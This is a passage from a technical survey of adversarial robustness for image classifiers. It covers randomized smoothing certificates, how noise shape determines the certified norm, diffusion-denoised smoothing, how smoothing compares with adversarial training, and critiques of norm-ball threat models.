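2. It runs $f$ on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts the votes for that label.
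3. It computes a lower confidence bound on $p_A$, low enough that the chance of overstating $p_A$ is at most $\alpha=0.001$. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of this kind.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, it returns the label and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the bound in place of $p_A$. Otherwise it abstains.

The fresh sample matters because the vote used to choose a label tends to overstate that label's support. The 0.1% is the chance that unlucky noise produces a false certificate, and it does not depend on what the attacker does.

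The label needs about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes to give a lower bound of 0.9. With the same share of 1,000 votes, the bound would be about 0.87 and the radius 0.56.

Predicting a label takes less computation than certifying it, because the defender needs to know only which label leads. The prediction algorithm compares the counts of the top two labels and abstains unless a fair coin would be unlikely to produce so large a lead. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 votes per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Predicting with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds per image, while certifying took 110 seconds.

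An attacker can make the system abstain without leaving the certified ball. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a perturbation of size 0.6 could reduce the vote for A to 53%. A is still the true majority label, as the theorem guarantees, but a sample of 100 votes will rarely establish that, so the system usually abstains. Cohen and colleagues note that a defender concerned about this could certify a smaller radius within which A leads by a set margin.

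Finite sampling also limits the radius when every vote agrees. If all $n$ votes go to A, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a label with that probability would win every vote with a chance of exactly $\alpha$. The largest radius that the algorithm can return is therefore $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$ this gives:

| Votes, all for A | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Largest certified radius |
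|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

Certifying a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million unanimous votes, even for a classifier that returns A for every input and so has no adversarial examples. Adding more noise raises the limit on the certified radius in proportion to $\sigma$, but it also destroys more of the image. In the ImageNet experiments, accuracy on clean images fell from 67% at $\sigma=0.25$ to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

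The certificate also depends on counting the classifier's vote on every noisy copy, but some systems discard copies on which the classifier is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that if a filter discards nine copies in ten and one label wins 90% of the rest, that label may hold only 9% of the Gaussian's probability. The proof applies to the 9%, not the 90%, because the share of copies that survive the filter can change when the attacker moves the input.

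Khilji and colleagues' smallest counterexample has a single input feature and $\sigma=1$. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which get one label, and those above 1, which get the other. At the input −0.1, the leading label gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, and putting the surviving shares into the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. They also found label changes within radii computed this way for a published filter. The simplest repair is to keep the discarded copies in the total when computing each label's share, which in this example gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

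### How the shape of the noise determines the norm

Gaussian noise leads to an L2 ball because the Gaussian looks the same in every direction, so only the length of $\delta$ matters. Noise of another shape certifies another set. Suppose the defender draws each pixel's noise uniformly between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, so that the noisy copies fill a cube. A perturbation moves the cube. Moving it by $\delta_i$ along one axis uncovers a slice whose share of the volume is $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$, so the whole move uncovers at most $\|\delta\|_1/(2\lambda)$. The vote for A cannot fall by more than this, and A keeps its majority as long as

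$$\|\delta\|_1<2\lambda\Big(p_A-\tfrac12\Big)$$

Cube-shaped noise thus certifies robustness within the diamond-shaped L1 ball. This difference in shape is another reason not to treat the noise as a prediction of the attacks.

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, worked out the best noise shape for each norm. With uniform noise, a perturbation shifts the region from which the noisy inputs are drawn, and the vote share can change by at most the fraction of the region's volume that moves outside its original position. The best shape of a given volume therefore minimises this fraction under the attacker's worst perturbation. This shape is the Wulff crystal, which physicists have studied since 1901 because it minimises a crystal's surface energy. It is a ball for L2 and a cube for L1. For L-infinity, it is a rhombus in two dimensions and has no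 simple description in high dimensions.

This optimality result covers inputs that the smoothed classifier only just gets right. The ranking can differ elsewhere. Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with L1 size, also certifies an L1 ball, with radius $-b\ln\big(2(1-p_A)\big)$ for a scale $b$, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) show in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*. At a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel, the L1 radii are:

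| Lower bound on $p_A$ | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

We therefore need experiments to determine which noise works better on real images. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the algorithm classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At an L1 radius of 1, Yang and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images with uniform noise, compared with 40% for Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 59% and 39%.

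For L2, the gains from replacing the Gaussian are small or absent. In high dimensions, almost all Gaussian noise lies close to a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values, so the base classifier almost never receives an image close to the original. Zhang and colleagues moved more of the noise towards the centre and gained one to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Yang and colleagues tried several other spherically symmetric distributions and found none that beat the Gaussian.

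The Neyman–Pearson argument also works for inputs without a norm. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies safety filters for images paired with text against an attacker who changes a limited number of words and perturbs the image within an L2 ball. Separate certificates for the text and the image cannot simply be combined, because the worst-case classifier can trade one kind of change against the other. Using a single likelihood ratio for the text and image together solves this. The defender still has to specify which word changes the attacker can make.

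### Why L-infinity certificates shrink as dimension grows

A perturbation that changes each of the $d$ input values by $r$ has L2 size $r\sqrt d$, so an L2 certificate of radius $R$ guarantees robustness only up to an L-infinity radius of $R/\sqrt d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so the L2 radius of 0.64 from the example gives an L-infinity radius of 2.9/255. For a $224\times224$ ImageNet input, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, and the same certificate gives only 0.4/255.

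The usual budgets are much larger than this. Certifying 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 radius of 1.74, which at $\sigma=0.5$ requires a lower bound of 99.97% on the vote. Certifying 4/255 on ImageNet requires an L2 radius of 6.1, which is more than even 100,000 unanimous votes can certify at $\sigma=1$.

Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other noise would suit other norms. Three papers from early 2020 showed that for L-infinity, no choice of noise removes the factor of $\sqrt d$. The argument in Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, is short. Suppose the defender adds independent noise of any shape to each input value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Consider a base classifier that adds up all the values and returns A when the total is below a threshold. Independent noise partly cancels, so the total varies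 by only about $\sigma\sqrt d$. An attacker who adds $e$ to every value raises the total by $ed$. The attack therefore succeeds once $e$ is of the order of $\sigma/\sqrt d$. Because the theorem has to hold for every base classifier, this one is enough to limit the certified L-infinity radius:

$$r_\infty\le\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the limit is 5.1/255 on CIFAR-10, less than twice what Gaussian noise achieves. Cube-shaped noise does far worse, even though it matches the shape of an L-infinity ball. Kumar and colleagues show that its certified radius is below $2\lambda/d$, or about 0.14/255 at the same standard deviation.

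Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. A certificate that holds for every base classifier requires the noise distribution to stay almost the same when any allowed perturbation shifts it, since otherwise some classifier could distinguish the two distributions. For a fixed L-infinity radius, this forces the noise variance on at least 99% of the pixels to grow in proportion to the dimension $d$. Because pixel values have a fixed range, they conclude that the noise eventually overwhelms the image. They also show that certifying an L2 radius and dividing it by $\sqrt d$ is close to the best smoothing can do.

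How much this matters depends on how much noise a classifier can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues observe that it can tolerate more on larger images. A $224\times224$ image has 16 times as many pixels as a $56\times56$ version, and averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. If $\sigma$ can therefore be four times larger, so can the L2 radius. The L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by $\sqrt d$, which is also four times larger, so it stays the same. This argument holds only to the extent that the extra pixels are redundant, and results so far have not confirmed it. Zhang and colleagues designed noise specifically for L-infinity and raised certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 from 25% to 32%, but obtained no useful certificates on ImageNet.

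Yang and colleagues extend the barrier to noise that varies from input to input. They identify its weakest assumption, which is that certificates use only the probabilities of the labels under noise. Measuring more about the base classifier could give larger radii, although an existing method that does so was about 100 times slower. Later work has looked for ways around the barrier. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) re-examines the certification process, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies noise in two lower-dimensional spaces to certify L2 robustness for the full image.

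### Removing the noise before the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificate is only useful if $f$ classifies very noisy images correctly. An ordinary network doesn't, because it wasn't trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added Gaussian noise. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed an alternative called denoised smoothing, which puts a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The two together count as the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged.

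Image generators turned out to be very good at the first job. A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove Gaussian noise from them. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a published diffusion model with a published classifier and trained neither further. For each vote, their method does the following:

1. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input.
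2. It finds the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matches $\sigma$, and rescales the noisy image to fit that stage.
3. It applies the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. It classifies the estimate.

A single denoising step gave better accuracy here than the many small steps used to generate an image from scratch, and it took hundreds of times less compute. Carlini and colleagues suggest that all the available information about the image is already present at the first step, and that each later step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra steps increase the variance of the result.

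These are certified accuracies on ImageNet, where an L2 radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel value by its full range or a thousand values by 8/255:

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best specially trained model before denoising | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

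Part of the gain comes from using a classifier and a diffusion model trained on more data than the earlier systems. After some further training of the classifier, the method certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 35.5% at radius 1.0.

The advantage disappears at large radii, which need more noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace a weakness to the denoiser's errors. Its output equals the clean image plus $\sigma$ times the error in its noise estimate, so the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on, and the difference grows with $\sigma$. They retrained the classifier on noise selected by a PGD-like search to make the denoised image as misleading as possible. This raised certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The search covers the defender's noise,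 not the attacker's perturbations, and the noise is Gaussian again at test time, so the theorem still applies.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) also builds on diffusion denoising but chooses $\sigma$ separately for each input. It reports relative gains of 15.6% to 20.0% over earlier input-dependent methods on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.5 to 1.0.

The amount of computation required remains an obstacle. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, estimate that certification usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input, too many for a small device that must certify its decisions as it makes them. They replace most of those runs with samples from a formula that approximates how the network's output varies under noise, and report speedups of up to 494 times on such devices. The confidence bound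 then limits the sampling error in the approximation, but the theorem requires a bound on the network's real votes, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximation is.

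## How the two methods compare

Adversarial training changes a network's weights so that attacks on it fail more often. Randomised smoothing leaves the network as it is and takes a vote over noisy inputs. In their basic forms, with PGD for training and Gaussian noise for voting, they compare as follows:

| | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Where randomness enters | Starting point of each attack during training | Noise in training and in every vote |
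| Training loss | Worst perturbation the attack finds | Average over noise |
| Kind of result | Tested: accuracy under stated attacks | Proved: a radius for each input, with a 0.1% chance of error |
| Cost of training | Ten extra forward and backward passes per weight update, with ten attack steps | Close to ordinary training, with one noisy copy per image |
| Cost of prediction | One run of the network | About 100 runs or more to predict, 10,000 to 100,000 to certify |
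| Promise outside the assumed set | None | None |

Adversarial training requires the defender to choose a perturbation budget before training starts. Smoothing instead returns a radius for each input after training, which helps a defender who knows the norm but not the budget. The choice of $\sigma$ still limits how large that radius can be.

In deployment, the defender sees only the submitted image, which may already be perturbed, and certifies a radius around it. If the perturbation is smaller than the radius, the original image would have received the same label. That label can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within the radius.

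### How an average can bound a worst case

Noise training lowers an average loss, yet smoothing gives a worst-case guarantee. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, explain the link with a simpler defence, which adds Gaussian noise to the input once and returns whatever label results. An attacker who adds $\delta$ moves the centre of the Gaussian. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new Gaussians overlap so much that no event can be much more likely under one than under the other. A wrong label is one such event, so an attacker with L2 budget $\epsilon$ can raise the error rate by at most

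$$2\Phi\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\Big)-1$$

For a budget of 0.5, the bound is 68 percentage points at $\sigma=0.25$, 38 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 20 at $\sigma=1$. It holds for any classifier but is useful only if the classifier is still accurate under that much noise. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at an L2 budget of 0.5.

The smoothing theorem gives a tighter guarantee because it uses the vote at each input. If 90% of noisy copies get label A at $\sigma=0.5$, the smoothing theorem guarantees that A keeps at least 61% of the vote under a perturbation of size 0.5, compared with 52% under Pinot and colleagues' bound.

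### One training loss for both methods

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained classifiers for both defences with nearly the same loss. They started from the TRADES objective, which adds a consistency term to the ordinary loss. For adversarial training, they used PGD to approximate the maximum in that term:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

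For smoothing, they replaced the worst perturbation with Gaussian noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\eta)\big)$$

The swap replaces a maximum with an average and also changes the size of the perturbation. With their $\sigma$ of 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 size of about 14, while a perturbation within 8/255 in L-infinity has an L2 size of at most 1.74. The robustness certificate comes from the vote at prediction time, and the second loss only trains the base classifier to vote consistently.

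Neither consistency term uses the correct label, so unlabelled images can help. Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 of them, had an ordinary classifier guess their labels, and added them to the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. These are the results:

| Version | L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 62.5%, tested | 89.7% |
| Gaussian noise, then voting | 2/255 | 63.8%, certified | 80.7% |

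The two robust accuracies are nearly equal, but the PGD version was tested with a perturbation budget four times as large, and only the smoothed version's accuracy is proven. The extra images raised the PGD version's tested accuracy by about seven points and the smoothed version's certified accuracy by about five. These gains required a robust loss, since ordinary training on the same images gave 0% accuracy under attack.

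In later work, adversarial training moved from web images to synthetic ones, while smoothing gained more from diffusion denoising. Carmon and colleagues' framework gives the two defences a shared training recipe. Later papers connect them more closely by proposing single formulas that contain both.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined the methods by using adversarial training to improve the classifier that smoothing certifies. Their attack looks for the perturbation that most reduces the average probability of the correct label across noisy copies:

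$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\;-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F_y(x+\delta+\eta)\big]$$

Here $F_y$ is the probability the base classifier assigns to the correct label. Cohen and colleagues had suggested averaging the loss over noisy copies instead, which puts the logarithm inside the expectation. They had found the resulting attacks ineffective.

An invented example with two labels and two noisy copies shows why the order of averaging and taking the loss matters. One perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 on both copies, so the average is 0.4 and the smoothed classifier is wrong. Another gives it 0.99 on one copy and 0.05 on the other, so the average is 0.52 and the smoothed classifier is still right. The average loss is 0.92 for the first perturbation and 1.50 for the second, because a single very low probability produces a large loss. An attack that maximises the average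 loss would therefore select the harmless perturbation. With Salman and colleagues' objective, the values are 0.92 and 0.65, so the attack would select the harmful one.

Each training step works like this:

1. The program draws between one and eight noise samples for each image.
2. It runs up to ten attack steps, using those samples to estimate the gradient of the objective.
3. It adds the same noise samples to the attacked image and trains the base classifier on the results.

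Certification then proceeds as before, so the proof doesn't depend on whether the attack found the worst perturbation. A poor attack would only make the certified radii smaller. The target of the attack does matter, though. When Salman and colleagues ran ordinary PGD against the base classifier during training and smoothed it afterwards, certified accuracy was noticeably lower.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column contains Sun and colleagues' measurements of a diffusion denoiser and a classifier that were not trained further for smoothing, at the best of three noise levels.

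| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Diffusion denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 28.6% |
| 1.75 | 10% | 24% | 7.3% |

Salman and colleagues proved certified accuracies for their classifiers that were even higher than the accuracy Cohen and colleagues' classifiers retained when tested against the new attack.

With further training of the classifier, denoising later overtook this method at radius 0.5 but not at 1.0. The comparison at 1.75 slightly understates how well denoising performs, since Sun and colleagues used a tenth as many votes, but that can't explain the 17-point gap. They credit a separately trained 2025 model with the best results at large radii.

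### Converting between L2 and L-infinity

Most adversarial training targets L-infinity perturbations, while Gaussian smoothing certifies an L2 ball. Converting a guarantee from either norm to the other weakens it considerably. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the L-infinity radius covered by an L2 guarantee is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx55.4$. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers an L-infinity radius of only about 2.3/255, and covering 8/255 requires an L2 radius of about 1.74. Conversely, an L-infinity guarantee for 8/255 covers an L2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an L2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into one value.

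An L2 ball that covers the 8/255 budget also contains perturbations that an L-infinity attacker cannot make. For example, turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which has an L2 size of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ and just fits inside the ball. A classifier must withstand these extra perturbations too in order to be certified.

Certified accuracy is low at the usual L-infinity budget. Salman and colleagues certified about 24% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.75, with a model that was 53% accurate on clean images. A year later, noise designed for L-infinity achieved 32% certified accuracy at 8/255. Bunzel reports that the adversarially trained leader on RobustBench has a tested accuracy of 75.28% at that budget and a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

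The conversion works surprisingly well at small budgets. At an L-infinity budget of 2/255, which needs an L2 radius of 0.435, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images with 86.2% clean accuracy. The best single network they list that was certified directly for L-infinity had 53.9% certified accuracy and 68.3% clean accuracy. An ensemble of such networks reached 63.6% certified accuracy but only 64.1% clean accuracy.

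A fairer comparison of the two methods uses the same norm for both. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench has 87.28% tested accuracy, while diffusion denoising with further training has 65.5% certified accuracy. These figures come from different classifiers, so the 22-point gap reflects both the difference in their robustness and any robustness that the proof does not establish.

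### Why smoothing can cost accuracy

More noise allows larger certificates but makes images harder to recognise. Sun and colleagues measured a diffusion-denoised classifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 86.6% for $\sigma=0.25$, 73.5% for 0.5 and 48.0% for 1.0.

Voting can also introduce errors even when the base classifier labels every clean image correctly. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) shows that voting shrinks the regions of input space that belong to some labels. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the base classifier correctly assigns label A between −1 and 1 and label B everywhere else. Near the edge of A's region, noise moves more than half of the copies into B's region. With $\sigma=1.4$, the smoothed classifier returns A only between about −0.47 and 0.47. Once $\sigma$ exceeds 1.48, it returns B everywhere, even at 0.

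The effect can be much stronger in high dimensions. At $\sigma=0.25$, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 14 away from it in L2 distance. If the region for a label were a ball of radius 13 centred on the image, almost every noisy copy would fall outside it. Real regions have more complicated shapes, so the loss depends on the label.

Mohapatra and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between labels. When they smoothed an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier with $\sigma=0.5$, more than three quarters of the labels had 0% accuracy while one had 98%. Training on noisy images helped, but some labels still lost more accuracy than others. The noise-trained classifier got 67% of cats and 92% of cars right at $\sigma=0.12$, and 22% of cats and 68% of ships right at $\sigma=1$. A single accuracy figure would not show how much worse the defence is for cats.

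Noise training also has a limit, since too much noise can make it mislabel training examples. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) models noise training as a vote in which each training example's label counts throughout the area around it. In one example, one negative and eight positive points lie on a plane, and each label counts within a disc around its point. If the discs have radius 1/8, none reaches another point and the vote reproduces every label. If they have radius 2, three positive discs cover the negative point, so the vote labels it positive.

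Gao and colleagues prove that for any training set of at least three points, there is a noise level above which the vote can't reproduce some labellings. Losing these labellings may reduce overfitting if they are wrong, but it lowers accuracy if the true labelling is among them. The theorem concerns this simplified vote and doesn't give the noise level at which a neural network starts to lose accuracy.

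Choosing the noise separately for each image can recover some of the loss. In Sun and colleagues' system, one smoothed classifier picks $\sigma$ and another uses it to label the image. The certificate holds only where the choice of $\sigma$ stays the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. After further training, the system had 70.5% clean accuracy and certified 6.7% of images at radius 2. The original classifier, with $\sigma$ fixed at 1, had 48.0% clean accuracy and certified 4.9% of images at that radius. Certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

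Adversarial training lowers accuracy too. Comparing models of the same or a similar architecture, Bunzel reports an average loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar images with 100 labels. Combining the methods does not avoid the trade-off. In one set of Salman and colleagues' runs at $\sigma=0.25$, raising the training budget from 0.25 to 2 increased certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 37% to 46% but lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 61%.

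### Complementary methods with a chosen geometry

A service that has to label images quickly can run an adversarially trained network once per image and accept robustness that has been tested but not proven. A defender who needs proof for individual decisions can instead collect thousands of votes for each one. Salman and colleagues showed that adversarial training can also make those votes more consistent, which enlarges the certificates.

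Both methods normally require the defender to choose in advance which kind of perturbation to defend against. PGD needs a set to project back into, and the shape of the smoothing noise determines which norm the certificate uses. To defend against rotations, for example, the defender would have to know to expect them, and then either search over angles in adversarial training or add random rotations instead of pixel noise in smoothing.

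## The case for wider perturbation sets

The main objection to norm balls is that real attackers can make many changes outside any ball of a practical size. Researchers have therefore proposed several wider sets. The defender still has to specify in advance what the attacker may do, so a wider set helps only if it contains the attack that is used.

### What real attackers have to preserve

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classified attackers by what they must preserve in the input, and looked for a realistic example of each kind:

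| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | No convincing example found |
| The content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An unsuspicious appearance | Disguising a banned visitor's face at an entrance with human guards |
| Some required content | Spam that delivers an advertisement, or malware that still works |
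| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Norm balls come closest to describing an attacker who must preserve the exact appearance of an input. Subtlety can help an attacker, because subtle attacks take longer to notice and are easier to deny. But an attacker who can't succeed subtly can make a larger change or start from a different input. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes.

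Papers on norm-bounded defences often use the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. An attacker can also leave the input alone and hope the classifier gets it wrong. Defences that lower clean accuracy, such as adversarial training, make this more likely to succeed. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was the better choice only if norm-bounded attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs.

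They also tested the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. When they let the attacker change any pixel more than two pixels from the digit's strokes, accuracy fell to 0%, although every digit stayed readable. A cruder attack, drawing a line at a random angle across the image, took a median of six tries to cause an error and required no knowledge of the network.

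### Why a small norm does not mean an unchanged image

Even when an attacker has to make changes that people won't notice, a norm is a poor measure of how noticeable those changes are. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states the general objection that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter had already supported this objection with a study of human perception in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018).

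Small shifts and rotations show that two images can look alike without being close in L2 distance. Suppose a CIFAR-10-sized image consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it by one pixel across the stripes swaps the two colors. All 3,072 values change by 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is the largest possible L2 change, about 55, but the picture still looks like the same stripes. Photographs change less, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the worst rotation and shift in their set cut an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76% to 31%.

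Recolouring can also make large numerical changes that people hardly notice. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a study in which viewers chose between original and altered images, so a score of 50% means no preference. When the researchers increased ordinary pixel noise to an average L-infinity size of about 0.34, viewers' preference for the noisy images fell from 49.7% to 33.2%. For larger recolourings, it fell only from 47.6% to 43.7%, which was not significant.

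A sticker is easy to see but doesn't change what the object is. One that covers 5% of a $224\times224$ photograph and changes the pixel values beneath it by 0.5 has an L2 size of about 43, while a perturbation within the usual ImageNet L∞ budget of 4/255 has an L2 size of at most 6.1. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects as attacks that are difficult even to specify mathematically.

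Closeness is not sufficient either, because a small change in the right place can alter what an image shows. Suppose that erasing ten white pixels, a change with an L2 size of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, turns a handwritten 7 into a 1. If the attacker spreads the same L2 size evenly over all 784 pixels, each changes by about 0.11, and the image still shows a 7 behind a faint haze. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a norm weights all pixels equally, although people pay more attention to some of them, such as those that form edges.

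Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, exploited this weakness with small perturbations that changed an image's class according to human labellers, while adversarially trained and certified classifiers kept their original answers. The certificates correctly guaranteed that the classifier's answer would stay the same, but that answer was now wrong.

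A larger budget does not fix the problem. In the experiment on digit backgrounds, the successful perturbations were so large that a ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits.

### The defence of norm balls

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a norm ball can be too weak a threat model, since real attackers don't stay within it, and too strong, since it assumes the attacker has complete control over the input. They still defend it for four reasons.

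Like Croce and colleagues, they regard robustness within a small ball as a minimum requirement. They add that a classifier without this robustness is relying on something irrelevant, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. The argument fails only when the budget is large enough for a perturbation to change the true label, as in the attack of Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that methods developed for norm balls work for other sets. A rotation, for example, has one parameter, its angle, which a defender can bound. They are right that the methods carry over. Engstrom and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, then classified each input by a vote over randomly transformed copies of it. Their best model was 56% accurate under the strongest spatial attack, compared with 34% for a standard network trained on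 random rotations and shifts.

The evidence that robustness itself carries over to other kinds of perturbation is weaker. Mangal and colleagues cite work in which norm-bounded robustness improved robustness to other changes. *Position Paper* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) cites a classifier trained for an L2 budget of 0.5. It was 66.65% accurate under L2 attacks and 0.76% accurate under attacks that bend the image, so an attacker who could choose between the two would choose bending.

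The third reason is that nobody can write down a formula for two images having the same meaning. If a second neural network judges similarity instead, an attacker may be able to fool both networks at once, which would make a certificate that relies on the second worthless. This is the strongest reply to the critics, because proofs need an exact definition of the perturbation set. But it doesn't rule out every alternative to pixel norms. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) develops certificates for a distance computed from the features of a fixed network. Such a certificate is sound for those features, but it doesn't show that they match human judgement.

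Lastly, Mangal and colleagues list benefits unrelated to security, including better transfer to new tasks and predictions that are easier to interpret. Gilmer and colleagues do not object to research with these aims. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped to introduce norm-bounded tests as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would generalise. By 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the toy problem directly and did not seem to generalise.

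### Training on several norms at once

A defender who expects both L-infinity and L1 attacks can train on both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, run a separate attack for each perturbation set $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n$ on every training image. Their "average" method trains on all the resulting images, and their "max" method trains only on the one with the highest loss:

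$$L_{\text{average}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\delta\in\Delta_i}L(f(x+\delta),y),\qquad L_{\text{max}}=\max_i\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta_i}L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

The max loss is the worst-case loss over the union of the sets, so it matches an attacker who picks the most effective kind of perturbation for each image. Both methods need computation proportional to the number of sets.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to perturbations bounded in one norm can rule out robustness to those bounded in another. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals the label with probability $p_0$, say 95%. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1. With $d=3{,}072$ and $\eta=0.054$, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all of them has the same sign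 as the label 99.9% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, about 0.11, can move the mean of every weak feature from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, so that all the weak features point to the wrong label. A classifier can resist this attack by using only the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can hardly change the sum of the weak ones, which is typically about 166, so a classifier can resist this attack by using only the weak features.

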